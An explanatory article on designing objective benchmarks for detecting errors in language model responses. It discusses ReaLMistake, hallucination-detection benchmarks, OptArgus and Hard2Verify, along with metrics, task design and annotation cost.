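# How to build an objective benchmark for detecting errors in language model outputs

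## What an error-detection benchmark measures and what it needs

An error-detection benchmark tests how well a person, a checking program or a language model can find mistakes in a language model's responses, such as a false date, a slip in a calculation or an ignored instruction. The benchmark is a set of responses, each with a label recording whether it contains an error. The person or program under test sees the responses without the labels and gives a verdict on each one. The score depends on how well the verdicts match the labels.

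The *response model* is the model that wrote the responses. The *error detector* is the person, model or program that decides whether a response contains an error. A *binary error label* marks a whole response as "error" or "no error", and the *reference label* is the one the builder treats as true when scoring a detector. Most of the difficulty is in getting the reference labels right. If a reference label is wrong, or if a reasonable person could defend the opposite one, a detector that gives the opposite label loses marks for a good answer.

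### One item and the detector's job

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) built the ReaLMistake benchmark from 900 responses by two 2023 models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. One of its shorter items comes from a task that requires the response model to either answer a factual question or label it unanswerable.

| Part of the item | Content |
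|---|---|
| Input: instructions | Answer as if the date were January 18, 2018. Give the reasoning first, without factual errors, then the answer. Call the question unanswerable if it contains incorrect information, is invalid in some other way, needs later knowledge, or treats a future event as past. |
| Input: question (reworded) | To which musical era does the Norwegian composer belong who gave his name to the Grieg crater on Mars? |
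| Response (GPT-4) | The composer is Edvard Grieg, born in 1843 and dead in 1907. The Romantic era ran from about 1800 to 1900, and his working years fell within it. Answer: the Romantic era. |
| Binary error label | Error |
| Error category | Parameterized knowledge (facts that the model must supply from its training) |
| Annotator's explanation | "The crater is on Mercury." |

Grieg was a Romantic composer, so a hurried reader would accept the response. The mistake is in the question's premise, which GPT-4 repeated even though the instructions required it to call the question unanswerable.

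A detector receives only the input and the response from the table. Kamoi and colleagues prompt model-based detectors to check the response against every instruction and requirement in the input, treat any breach as an error, explain their reasoning, and finish with one of two set sentences, one for each label. The prompt is worded the same way for every task and gives no hint about the kind of error to look for. Because detectors must check every requirement, their job is broader than that of a factuality checker, which looks only for false or unsupported statements.

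Five models served as detectors on the Grieg item. GPT-4 (a later version), Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 1.5 72B all repeated the claim about Mars and found no error. Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B answered "error", which matches the reference label, but for bad reasons: Mixtral's explanation was that the response had not mentioned the assumed date, and Llama 2's was that the question treated a future event as past. Both answers count as correct although neither explanation identifies the mistake about Mars, so scores on binary labels can overstate how often a detector has located the error. Kamoi and colleagues read a sample of explanations by hand and found that openly available models often gave faulty reasoning even when their label was right.

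The label also covers the whole response, not only its last line. Llama 2, in its other role as response model, did classify the same question as unanswerable, but on the grounds that Grieg could not have been composing in 1973, when astronomers supposedly named the crater. The annotators marked that response as an error too, because its reasoning was invalid.

### Judging one response and ranking two

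Much of the research on evaluating language models instead uses *pairwise* evaluation, in which a judge reads two responses to the same input and picks the better one. Judging a single response against a fixed standard is called *pointwise* evaluation. Kamoi and colleagues say that ranking and graded rating scales are popular because recent models often make no obvious mistake and many tasks involve taste. People who cannot say whether an essay is "correct" can still say which of two essays they prefer. Over many inputs, such preferences show which of two models does better overall.

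Pairwise preferences do not show a user which output to discard. For the Grieg question, one judge might prefer Llama 2's response because it reaches the right classification, and another might prefer GPT-4's because its reasoning is coherent, but both responses contain an error. When both responses are sound, one must still be ranked below the other.

Comparisons between responses cannot establish which ones are acceptable, however many are collected, unless someone has also judged some responses on their own. Suppose each response *r* has a quality *q(r)* and is acceptable when *q(r)* reaches a threshold *t*. Comparing responses A and B shows only whether *q(A) − q(B)* is positive or negative. Adding the same amount to every quality score would leave the rankings unchanged but could move any number of responses across *t*. In practice, users also often have only one response, with nothing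 to compare it to.

### Recall, precision, false-positive rate and F1

A detector's score on binary labels depends on four counts. In this invented example, 60 of 100 responses contain an error.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response contains an error | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Response contains no error | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of real errors that the detector flags (24 of 60, or 40%). *Precision* is the share of flags that are right (24 of 30, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound responses that the detector flags (6 of 40, or 15%). Low recall hurts a user who trusts whatever passes the check, and low precision wastes the time of a user who follows up each flag.

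*F1* folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / 1.20 ≈ 0.53

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than the ordinary average (0.60 here) is, so a detector cannot make up for very poor recall with perfect precision. In counts, F1 is 2 × 24 / (2 × 24 + 6 + 36). This formula leaves out the 34 sound responses that the detector correctly passed, which is a reason to report the false-positive rate alongside F1.

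Precision and recall can differ widely, as scores on ReaLMistake show. One of its tasks requires the response model to check every part of a claim against supplied evidence. When the June 2023 version of GPT-4 judged its own responses to that task, its precision was 100% and its recall 6.8%, for an F1 of 12.7 out of 100. About 88 of the 140 responses contained an error, and GPT-4 flagged around six of those and no correct responses. Human experts reached 95.5% on both precision and recall on a sample of 35 responses. These results don't show what current detectors can do, because the models that Kamoi and colleagues tested date from early 2024 or before.

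### What a suitable task must offer

A builder cannot take just any pile of model outputs and start labelling. Kamoi and colleagues set out four requirements for a task that is to supply the responses:

- The task involves no subjectivity or ambiguity, so that people can give objective labels.
- The errors resemble those that models make in real applications.
- The errors fall into several categories.
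- The task is hard enough that strong models fail at it.

They add a proviso to the last requirement: the task must not be so hard that human annotators cannot do the checking.

They define objective errors as errors that people can detect without ambiguity or subjectivity, in a binary way and with high inter-annotator agreement, meaning that separate annotators mostly give the same label. Agreement is the part of this definition that a builder can measure, but it doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. Five annotators who all wrongly believe that the Grieg crater is on Mars would agree perfectly, so a builder has to give annotators the same rules and good evidence before their agreement means much.

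Summarization is a realistic task for a benchmark, since people often use models to shorten documents, but its errors are hard to label objectively. A good summary has to include the important content of its source, and readers disagree about what is important. Suppose a model summarizes a court ruling and leaves out the dissenting opinion. One annotator may mark this as an error while another does not, even though both have read the ruling and the summary correctly. There is then no objective way to score a detector that flags the summary.

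Kamoi and colleagues accept that summaries can be used to test a detector that checks only factual consistency, because a statement either agrees with the source or does not. Summaries are unsuitable when the label has to cover everything that could be wrong with them, including the choice of content. A builder who wants to keep a partly subjective task can therefore narrow the label, but the benchmark will then test detection of fewer kinds of error.

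Word sorting has the opposite problem. Its answers can be checked objectively, but few people need a language model to sort words. BIG-Bench Mistake, an earlier benchmark, uses this and similar logical tasks for its 2,778 items with binary labels. Kamoi and colleagues object that such tasks, including chess, have different properties from practical uses. Their objection rests on plausibility, as they report no experiment in which detectors did well on word sorting but badly on everyday errors.

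The ReaLMistake results give this indirect support, because detection skill transferred poorly even among the benchmark's three tasks. When the June 2023 GPT-4 judged its own responses, its F1 was 63.1 on inventing mathematics problems, 12.7 on checking claims against evidence and 20.0 on the unanswerable questions. A builder who had used only the mathematics task would have greatly overrated that detector. This spread is also the best evidence that a benchmark needs several categories. Earlier pointwise sets were often narrow. SummEdits covers only faithfulness to a source text, and WikiBio GPT-3 covers only factual knowledge.

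Difficulty matters because the builder needs errors to label, and a model that rarely fails produces few. Checking one ReaLMistake response took about six minutes. At that rate, if the response model erred in only 2% of its responses, annotators would need about five hours to find each error.

### A second list, for hallucinations

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list, with seven properties, for the related task of evaluating hallucination detection. Hallucination usually means content that a model fabricates or that conflicts with its sources. The paper focuses mainly on retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and the model answers from them. The table shows each property beside the nearest requirement in the earlier list.

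| Property in Chen and colleagues | What it means | Nearest requirement in Kamoi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organic hallucinations | Errors from a model's natural responses, with none written in by hand or produced on request | Errors like those in real use |
| Human-verified test labels | Labels from people, with open reporting of the annotators' number, expertise and agreement | Objective labels |
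| Long context | Tasks in high demand whose errors even experts are slow to spot | None; they avoid very long inputs |
| Realistic training labels | Extra data for training detectors, with the kinds of labelling mistakes that occur in practice | None |
| Comprehensive types | Both statements that contradict the source (intrinsic) and statements that the source cannot confirm (extrinsic) | Several categories of error |
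| Several response models | Responses from more than one model, preferably modern or popular ones | None stated, though ReaLMistake uses two |
| Several domains | Responses from different subject areas | A variety of tasks |

Chen and colleagues consider organic hallucinations and human-verified labels essential to any benchmark. They compared 23 existing sets with their list and found that none had all seven properties. HADES and HaluEval fall short on organic errors, since the errors in HADES come from a model refilling masked words in a text and those in HaluEval from a model prompted to hallucinate. Only five sets involve retrieved documents. Two of these, DelucionQA and FACTS, do not include the model responses, and DelucionQA draws on a car manual alone. Source texts in the other three, HaluEval, RAGTruth and Dolly (NC), average between about 340 and 3,100 characters. Fewer than half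 of the 23 sets combine both types of hallucination, several response models and several domains. The largest gap is in noisy training labels. No set supplied them ready-made, although a researcher could construct them from the individual votes published with two sets, SHROOM and Mu-SHROOM.

That verdict partly reflects how the list was made. Chen and colleagues wrote it alongside their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, which has all seven properties, just as ReaLMistake meets every requirement in the paper that introduced it. They describe the list as a practical framework drawn from gaps in the literature and concede that other properties, such as finer-grained labels or a wider range of tasks, may also be desirable. TRIVIA+ contains only question answering. A builder who wants only a test set also doesn't need noisy training labels, which Chen and colleagues use to study how labelling mistakes affect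 detectors.

The lists differ most on what makes a label trustworthy. Kamoi and colleagues choose a task on which people can agree, while Chen and colleagues rely on the labelling procedure, collecting up to six votes per sentence on material they picked partly because it is hard to label. After two rounds of training, their individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. More votes can correct for carelessness but cannot settle a case that the rules leave open, so human verification is necessary for an objective benchmark but not sufficient.

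Excluding long inputs, as ReaLMistake does, keeps the labels accurate but omits a common use of language models and possibly a weakness of detectors. On TRIVIA+, every detector that Chen and colleagues broke down by length had an F1 score 0.09 to 0.23 lower on source texts over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. Some of that drop may come from wrong reference labels, since long texts are also hard for annotators.

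## Writing tasks whose answers can be judged right or wrong

In what they call a bottom-up approach, Kamoi and colleagues first listed criteria that people can apply objectively, then wrote tasks on which those criteria cover nearly every possible error. When a benchmark starts from a popular task instead, such as summarization or essay writing, part of the marking usually depends on taste.

Each of the list's four criteria covers one thing a response depends on: the instructions in the input, the context supplied with them, the model's reasoning, and the facts it retains from training.

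### Four criteria and where each stops being objective

*Reasoning correctness* requires the reasoning in a response to be logically valid. Annotators can judge this as right or wrong because a step either follows from the earlier ones or does not, and annotators in several earlier studies had already marked reasoning this way. Judgments about the style of the reasoning are less objective. In ReaLMistake's mathematics task, annotators also had to mark "unnatural and unnecessary steps" as reasoning errors, but a roundabout step can be valid, and two careful people may disagree about whether it is unnatural.

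*Instruction-following* covers only requirements that the prompt states explicitly, and Kamoi and colleagues call it objective provided that those requirements are objective. For example, anyone can check whether a response includes a given phrase by searching for it. The mathematics task also requires "reasonable" values, which is less definite. An answer of half a person is clearly unreasonable, but a runner who covers 50 kilometres in three hours is harder to judge.

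Under *context-faithfulness*, a response must agree with the supplied text and must not ignore any part of it. If the input bars outside knowledge, the response may use only that text. Annotators can settle most cases by comparing the two texts. Cases are harder to judge when the support depends on an inference. If a source says that a woman "returned to her native Leeds", most readers would accept this as support for "she was born in Leeds", but a strict reader might not.

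*Parameterized knowledge* requires the facts that the model supplies from training to be correct. This criterion is objective for dates of birth and the names of craters, because people can look them up. It is less objective for conventions, such as the dates of musical periods. GPT-4's response about Grieg dated the Romantic era from about 1800 to 1900, but reference works give different boundaries. The annotators were allowed to use Wikipedia or any other reliable source, so two of them could consult sources that disagree.

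### Three tasks built from older datasets

The mathematics task starts from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with worked solutions. For each problem, a script identified the types of number in it, and GPT-4 extracted seven other properties, such as the topic, a key phrase and the operations used in the solution. The prompt barred GPT-4 from using "like" or "such as", to avoid open-ended requirements such as "a setting like a racetrack". The builders chose two to four properties per item, keeping only those they considered objective. The response model must write a new problem that has these properties and then solve it. Some general rules apply to every item. For example, the problem must have a unique answer and contain no unneeded information, and the solution must not approximate. The criteria are instruction-following and reasoning correctness. Countless problems would satisfy the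 requirements, but an annotator can still check each requirement.

Such requirements can easily go wrong. One published item calls for a problem about relative speed on a circular track that contains the phrase "Marla completes 32 laps around the track per hour" and has a solution that rounds to the nearest whole number. If rounding counts as approximation, no response can satisfy both this requirement and the general rule against approximation, so any response would be correctly labeled an error. GPT-4 wrote a problem about how far Marla runs in 2.5 hours, which involves no relative speed, so its response contains an error whether or not rounding counts as approximation.

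The same item is also ambiguous about which types of number are required. According to the item, the solution "should include" integers, numbers with one and two decimal places, and fractions, and no other type of number. The annotator took this to mean that every listed type was required, and faulted GPT-4 for using no number with two decimal places. Another reader could take it as a list of permitted types. If GPT-4 had met every other requirement, the label would have depended on the annotator's reading.

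For fact verification, the starting point is WiCE, which pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the web pages cited for them and records whether the pages support each sentence fully, partially or not at all. Kamoi and colleagues made three changes:

- They cut the long web pages down to extracts containing the supporting sentences and some randomly chosen ones.
- They merged "partially supported" into "not supported", so that one unsupported detail is enough to sink a claim.
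- They told the response model to check every piece of information in the claim and to give the line numbers of the supporting evidence.

The response must end with one of three fixed sentences, stating that the claim is supported, not supported, or unclear because the verification itself is ambiguous. Annotators judge the response on context-faithfulness and reasoning correctness. They treat the claim as part of the context, so a response that skips a detail of the claim contains an error even if the final verdict is right.

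The answerability task, which supplied the Grieg item, comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The builders removed the passages, so that the response model has to rely on memory, and had GPT-4 improve the wording. They then tried to make the questions unanswerable in three ways. In one third of the items, GPT-4 added a true detail containing a number and altered the number slightly. In another third, it added a true detail and falsified something else in it, such as a noun or verb. For the rest, the builders set the assumed date one year before a year mentioned in the original passages, so that at least one event in the passages is in the future. Annotators judge the responses on parameterized knowledge and reasoning correctness.

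These alterations don't determine the label, because the event moved into the future may be irrelevant to the question, and some HotpotQA questions already contained mistakes. Annotators therefore had to check all the information in every question.

Kamoi and colleagues say that the prompts define all three tasks well enough for binary labelling without further instructions. But they gave annotators nine pages of guidance, some of which settles cases that the prompts leave open. For example, when a question contains two mistakes, a response needs to point out only one. The answerability prompt doesn't mention this, so a detector that sees only the prompt and the response might reasonably flag a response for not mentioning the other mistake.

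The input should state any rule that can change a binary label, so that the response model and the detector both receive it. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) applies a similar principle to its marking criteria, requiring that the judge be able to decide each one from its wording and the response alone. It names reliance on unstated facts as one of the main reasons such criteria fail.

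### What the 3.8% filter shows

Before publishing ReaLMistake, Kamoi and colleagues removed responses with errors outside the four criteria, such as bad grammar, and responses that required subjective judgment to label. Annotators could mark a case "not_sure" if they could not decide whether a minor mistake counted as an error or if the input was invalid, and the researchers removed all such cases. The filter removed 3.8% of cases, or about 36 if 900 remained. Kamoi and colleagues take this low rate as a sign that the tasks are properly designed.

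The figure shows that trained annotators rarely got stuck on these tasks. It would be more informative alongside the same figure for an ordinary summarization task, which the paper doesn't report. It also counts grammar mistakes together with subjective cases, so the share due to subjectivity alone is unknown.

The filter is much weaker evidence that the remaining labels are beyond dispute, because it catches only doubts that somebody notices. An annotator who reads an ambiguous requirement one way, without seeing the other reading, will label the response confidently. The Marla item, for example, stayed in the benchmark despite its conflicting requirements. One person labelled each response and another verified the label, which is a less demanding test than having both label it independently.

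Human experts' results suggest that some difficulty remained. On 35 of GPT-4's responses to the mathematics task, experts found 81.8% of the errors recorded in the reference labels, and everything they flagged was labelled an error. They may have overlooked the rest because each response has many requirements to check, or they may have read some requirements differently.

### Fixing the evidence in advance

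Even a precise question has no definite answer until the builder says what counts as evidence. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, distinguishes between statements that a fixed body of evidence supports, contradicts, or leaves undetermined. The evidence can be a supplied source, retrieved documents, or knowledge of the world at a stated time. Faithfulness means agreement with the source, and factuality means agreement with the world.

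An answer can be supported by its source but false, or true but unsupported by its source. For example, a model might answer questions about a bridge using a museum leaflet that says the bridge opened in 1894, when it really opened in 1884, and doesn't name the engineer.

| Response | Relative to the leaflet | In the world | Label if only the leaflet counts | Label if world knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
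| The bridge opened in 1894 | Supported | False | No error | Error |
| The bridge opened in 1884 | Contradicted | True | Error | No error |
| The right engineer's name | Undetermined | True | Error | No error |

All three labels flip depending on which evidence the annotator uses. Even careful annotators could disagree on every row if they have not been told which evidence to use.

A ReaLMistake item about the rugby player Mick Adams shows how the input can determine whether a response is correct. The claim is that Adams was born in Widnes, England, and died aged 65 in Tamworth, Australia. The evidence is a BBC article that reports his death at 65 and calls him a former captain at Widnes, but gives neither his birthplace nor his place of death. GPT-4 treated the captaincy as proof of the birthplace, identified the place of death as missing, and concluded that it was unclear whether the claim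 was supported.

The annotators marked this as an error, partly because the verdict should have been "not supported". The input rules out outside knowledge and defines "not supported" to include anything the evidence doesn't mention, so the label would be the same even if a biographer could confirm every detail of the claim. An annotator who was allowed to look Adams up might have called the claim supported, and without the definition, "unclear" would have been defensible because the article doesn't mention the point.

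Questions about world knowledge also need a date, because the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change between when an annotator labels a response and when someone tests a detector on it. ReaLMistake guards against this by including assumed dates in its answerability task. A benchmark builder can also store the passages that justify each label, because web pages change too.

### Turning "summarise this report well" into a checkable task

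Suppose a user gives a model an inspection report on a road bridge and asks it to "summarise this report well". "Well" covers accuracy, coverage, length and style, which can only partly be judged objectively. To make the task checkable, the benchmark builder first has to decide who will use the summary. A traffic manager deciding which lorries may cross needs a few particular facts, and the builder can ask for those explicitly.

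| Requirement in the new prompt | How an annotator checks it |
|---|---|
| 1. Give the date of the inspection. | Compare with the report |
| 2. Give the recommended weight limit. | Compare with the report |
| 3. Give the estimated cost of repairs. | Compare with the report |
| 4. If the report lacks one of these facts, write "not stated" for it. | Search the report for the fact |
| 5. Make no statement that the report doesn't support. | Check each statement against the report |
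| 6. Use at most 120 words. | Count them |

The prompt ends with two more rules: a response that breaks any requirement contains an error, and leaving out other content is not an error.

The date, the weight limit and the cost have separate rows because a criterion that combines several requirements has no clear verdict when a response meets only some of them. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* requires its annotators to split such criteria. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models recognise problems in professional work without being prompted, similarly replaces broad questions about quality with specific claims that are true or false.

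The rule about omissions is needed because readers disagree about whether an omission makes a text inaccurate. In *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for marking responses against lists of criteria, a second annotation pass covered 50 items without access to the reference labels. On the yes-or-no criterion "factual accuracy", the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.622, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements were typically over whether an omission counted as a factual gap, so a criterion can sound factual without being objective. Kappa was higher, at 0.870, for "naturalness", which sounds far more subjective. Part of that difference may come from the statistic, because *Autorubric* gives partial credit for near misses on its graded scales but not on yes-or-no criteria.

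The prompt also allows no partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared a three-way marking scheme with a binary one. With binary marking, agreement between human annotators and model judges rose from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76, measured by an F1 score averaged over the possible marks. The change would probably have raised agreement somewhat in any case, because two options leave fewer ways to disagree than three. The higher agreement still helps a builder who needs only a binary label, but it doesn't show that people understood the criteria any better.

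A list of clear requirements may still not determine a verdict on the whole response. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives a travel-planning example with pass-or-fail criteria but no rule for trading one off against another. Different weightings are compatible with these criteria, so the criteria don't determine which response is better, even if a judge and a human agree on one. A benchmark can avoid weights by counting any unmet requirement as an error.

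It does not help when the requirements cannot all be met, as in the Marla item. Before annotation begins, the builder should therefore write at least one response that satisfies everything in the prompt. Otherwise, if 120 words are too few, annotators could label 500 responses as errors before anyone notices.

Annotators will still sometimes disagree about requirement 5. For example, if a girder has lost 20% of its steel according to the report, they have to decide whether that supports theummary's phrase "badly corroded". The builder could require summaries to copy condition ratings word for word, but the summaries would then be stiffer and less natural.

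### What the rewriting costs in realism

The new bridge task no longer tests whether the model can work out what matters in the report, which is probably what the user wanted most. If the report describes a new crack in a main girder, a summary that omits the crack but meets all six requirements gets the label "no error". A detector that flags the omission then loses marks, even though the traffic manager would have wanted the warning. The binary rule also treats a summary of 121 words the same as one that gives the wrong weight limit.

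ReaLMistake has similar drawbacks. Teachers may ask a model for mathematics problems, but few would specify a phrase about Marla's laps and a list of number types. People do ask questions with false premises, but rarely ones that another model created by adding a small falsehood to a sound question. Fact verification is closest to ordinary work, since its claims and sources come from Wikipedia and the pages it cites. Kamoi and colleagues defend the tasks by arguing that they involve skills needed in real applications, namely arithmetic reasoning, fact verification and factual knowledge. That is plausible, but they did not test whether detectors perform similarly on the looser requests that people usually write, and shared skills don't guarantee it.

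A builder can reduce the loss by taking requirements from objective rules that people already follow, such as a newspaper's style guide, the compulsory fields on an insurance form or the word limit for a grant application. The builder can also report how many real requests had to be rejected because they could not be made decidable, so that readers can see how much of ordinary use the benchmark leaves out.

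The alternative is to keep subjective tasks and give up on a single correct label. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks could collect several annotators' verdicts on each response and average them into an error score. They see three difficulties:

- The annotators would have to represent the range of opinion among people in general.
- Someone would have to decide how to score a yes-or-no detector against divided votes.
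- The labelling would cost much more.

If six out of ten annotators call a summary faulty, it is unclear how much to penalize a detector for passing it. A narrower task, whose answers can be judged right or wrong, is usually better for comparing detectors that give yes-or-no verdicts, as long as nobody treats the scores as a measure of performance on requests in general.

### When an objective check measures the wrong thing

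An objective check can still miss the errors that the benchmark's builder cares about. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low.

Optimization modelling is a clear example. The response model turns a practical problem described in words into a mathematical model, then writes code for a solver, a program that finds the best solution. Many benchmarks mark the result by checking whether the best value found matches a reference value, so annotators have no reason to disagree.

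Take a company that must choose exactly two of three projects so as to make the most profit. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if the company chooses project *i* and 0 if not, and let *pᵢ* be the project's profit. The correct model is:

maximise *p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃*, subject to *x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 2*

Suppose the response model writes "≤ 2" instead of "= 2", which changes "exactly two" to "at most two". With profits of 9, 7 and 4, both versions select the first two projects and return 16, so this test misses the error. With profits of 9, −2 and −5, the correct version returns 7 because it must include a loss-making project, while the faulty version selects only the first project and returns 9.

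Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, measured how often outputs with a matching number contain such faults. They gave the same 484 problems to thirteen language models, and experts in operations research reviewed all 6,292 outputs, including the mathematics and the code. The results for four of the models show the range.

| Response model | Value matches the reference | Whole output correct | Structurally wrong among matches |
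|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |

Across all thirteen models, 580 of the 4,788 matching answers, or about 12%, came from structurally wrong outputs. These faults were spread unevenly enough among the models to change their ranking. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B ranked first by matching values but seventh by fully correct outputs.

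The 31.1% figure comes from one small model and is not an estimate for current frontier systems. Li and colleagues left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4 because those models would have made too few errors on these fairly easy problems. The experts also counted faults that did no harm with the data supplied, which is the right standard only if someone might reuse the model in the answer with other data. Companies generally reuse such models as costs and demand change.

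Labeling by matching values would have marked those 580 outputs "no error". Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning create the same problem in other tasks.

One remedy is to run the code on altered data, such as the second set of profits in the example. Li and colleagues included small checks of this kind when they certified their reference solutions. Altered data will not expose every fault, because a missing constraint goes undetected unless it changes the answer for some version of the data. Expert review catches more faults but costs more, and reviewers must accept models that look different but are equivalent. For instance, minimising negative profit is a standard way to maximise profit.

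A builder can look for such gaps before collecting any responses. *KWBench* lists the common errors it expects on each task and treats the mandatory criteria as too easy if a response containing those errors would pass. For the three projects, "at most two" is a predictable error, and a check on the value 16 would miss it. The builder would then know to vary the profits or to have annotators judge the constraint itself.

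## Making tasks hard for strong models but checkable by people

If a task is too easy for the response model, annotators will find few errors to label, but if it is much harder, they may not recognise the errors. Kamoi and colleagues give examples of both problems. Grade-school mathematics was already too easy for the strong models of early 2024. Tasks that require expert knowledge or very long texts were too difficult for annotators, and for researchers who might later analyse a detector's failures.

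### Tasks that are harder to do than to check

Kamoi and colleagues therefore chose activities that need no advanced knowledge but that earlier studies had found hard for language models: following several requirements at once (the mathematics task), comparing texts in detail (fact verification) and noticing small factual errors (the answerability task). The inputs average about 120 to 520 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the material doesn't go beyond high-school mathematics and facts found in Wikipedia.

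Annotators have two advantages over the response model on these tasks. They can check one requirement at a time, whereas the model has to satisfy all of them in the same response. They can also look facts up, whereas the model has to rely on memory.

The tasks were hard for the models of the time. GPT-4 made an error in 62% to 63% of its responses to each task, and Llama 2 70B in 80% to 81%. These error rates are so similar across three quite different tasks that the builders may have tuned the tasks or selected responses to make the rates match. If so, the figures are not a reliable estimate of how often the models failed.

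Experts also reproduced most of the labels, with an average F1 of 95.7 out of 100 across the samples they judged. They found 97% to 100% of the errors made by Llama 2, the weaker model, but only 82% to 96% of GPT-4's. The samples are small, but they suggest that a stronger model's errors are harder for people to spot as well as rarer.

These are 2024 results for response models released in 2023, and a builder who reused the prompts today should not expect the same yield. GPT-4 broke at least one instruction in 57% of its mathematics responses. As a rough model, suppose that each prompt has four requirements and that the model fails each one independently with probability *f*. The share of responses with at least one failure is then:

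1 − (1 − *f*)⁴

A share of 57% corresponds to a failure rate of *f* ≈ 19% per requirement. If a newer model failed each requirement only 2% of the time, the share would drop to about 8%. Getting back to 57% would take about 42 requirements, and annotators would have to check every one in every response. The 2% is invented, and real requirements are not independent, but keeping a task difficult by lengthening the list clearly creates a lot of checking work. Requirements that interact are more promising. For example, the prompt could ask for a problem that uses three given fractions and has a whole number as its answer. The model has to plan the whole problem around that combination, but an annotator can still check it in a minute.

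### What a low error share costs

If annotators label responses without filtering them first, the number they must label is the number of responses with errors the benchmark needs, divided by the share of responses that contain errors. The table uses ReaLMistake's rate of six minutes per response (90 hours for all 900) and assumes a benchmark that needs 300 responses with errors.

| Error share | Responses to label | Hours of labelling | Time per error found |
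|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 375 | 38 | 8 minutes |
| 62% | 484 | 48 | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 1,500 | 150 | 30 minutes |
| 5% | 6,000 | 600 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 10 hours |

A benchmark needs some correct responses to measure false alarms. But if 5% of the responses contain errors, annotators who need 300 faulty responses would also have to label 5,700 correct ones, many more than the benchmark needs.

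Labeling only the responses that an existing detector flags saves time, but it fills the benchmark with errors that detector can already find. The benchmark would then be easier for later detectors than real use.

A small pilot can show whether a task is hopeless, but it is too imprecise to set the budget. Suppose annotators label 50 responses in five hours and find three errors. The estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%. Collecting 300 errors could then take from about 1,800 to 24,000 responses.

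### Olympiad proofs and expert annotators

The opposite choice is to accept slow, expert labelling in return for problems that the best models still get wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics. By then, models were close to perfect on some competitions with short numerical answers. For example, GPT-5 Pro scored above 96.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. *Hard2Verify* instead uses questions that mostly ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, which a program cannot mark by comparing final values.

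They took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. Three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote step-by-step solutions without web search or other tools. The researchers discarded unusable responses, including some with a few long, dense steps, and kept 200. Mathematical experts, most of them with advanced degrees, labelled all 1,860 steps.

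Several choices made this labelling feasible. Annotators could consult the official solutions, and the researchers left out problems that depend on an image. Splitting the solutions into steps let annotators check one inference at a time. The researchers refined the instructions after a pilot round, and each annotation then went through three rounds of review.

Under the strict labelling rule, a step was wrong if it contained a mistake, followed from an earlier mistake, or used a result without stating and justifying it properly. Annotators therefore didn't have to decide whether a later step would have been acceptable if the earlier ones had been right.

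Some judgments under this rule are clear-cut. In one solution to an IMO shortlist problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated an equality as general after proving it at only one point. Other judgments are more debatable. The annotators faulted Claude Sonnet 4 for citing the standard Weyl equidistribution theorem without specifying the estimate it was using, but mathematicians differ about how much of this detail a proof must include. The same solution also omitted a case, which is a clearer error.

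Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of work, or at least 2.5 hours per response, about 25 times as long per response as ReaLMistake. But the two approaches can take similar amounts of time per faulty response. If every Hard2Verify response had contained an error, each faulty response would have taken 2.5 hours to obtain. A task that takes six minutes per response needs the same time if only 4% of responses contain errors. This comparison leaves out both mathematicians' higher pay and the extra value of labels for each step.

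The annotators marked 780 steps, or 42%, as wrong. There were fewer than 780 separate mistakes, because an early mistake can make every step that depends on it wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right but produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72.

Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as detectors. Their main score, "balanced F1", is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps that a detector passes and the share of wrong steps that it flags. Ordinary F1 uses precision instead of the first rate. The paper also gives the plain average of these two rates, so both can be calculated. If *a* is the average and *h* the harmonic mean, the rates are *a* ± √(*a*(*a* − *h*)). In the table, the higher rate is assumed to be the one for correct steps, since the detectors generally erred on the side of passing steps.

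| Detector | Balanced F1 | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 97% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 98% | 10% |

All five passed most correct steps. They differed mainly in how many wrong steps they flagged, and the weakest passed nearly everything.

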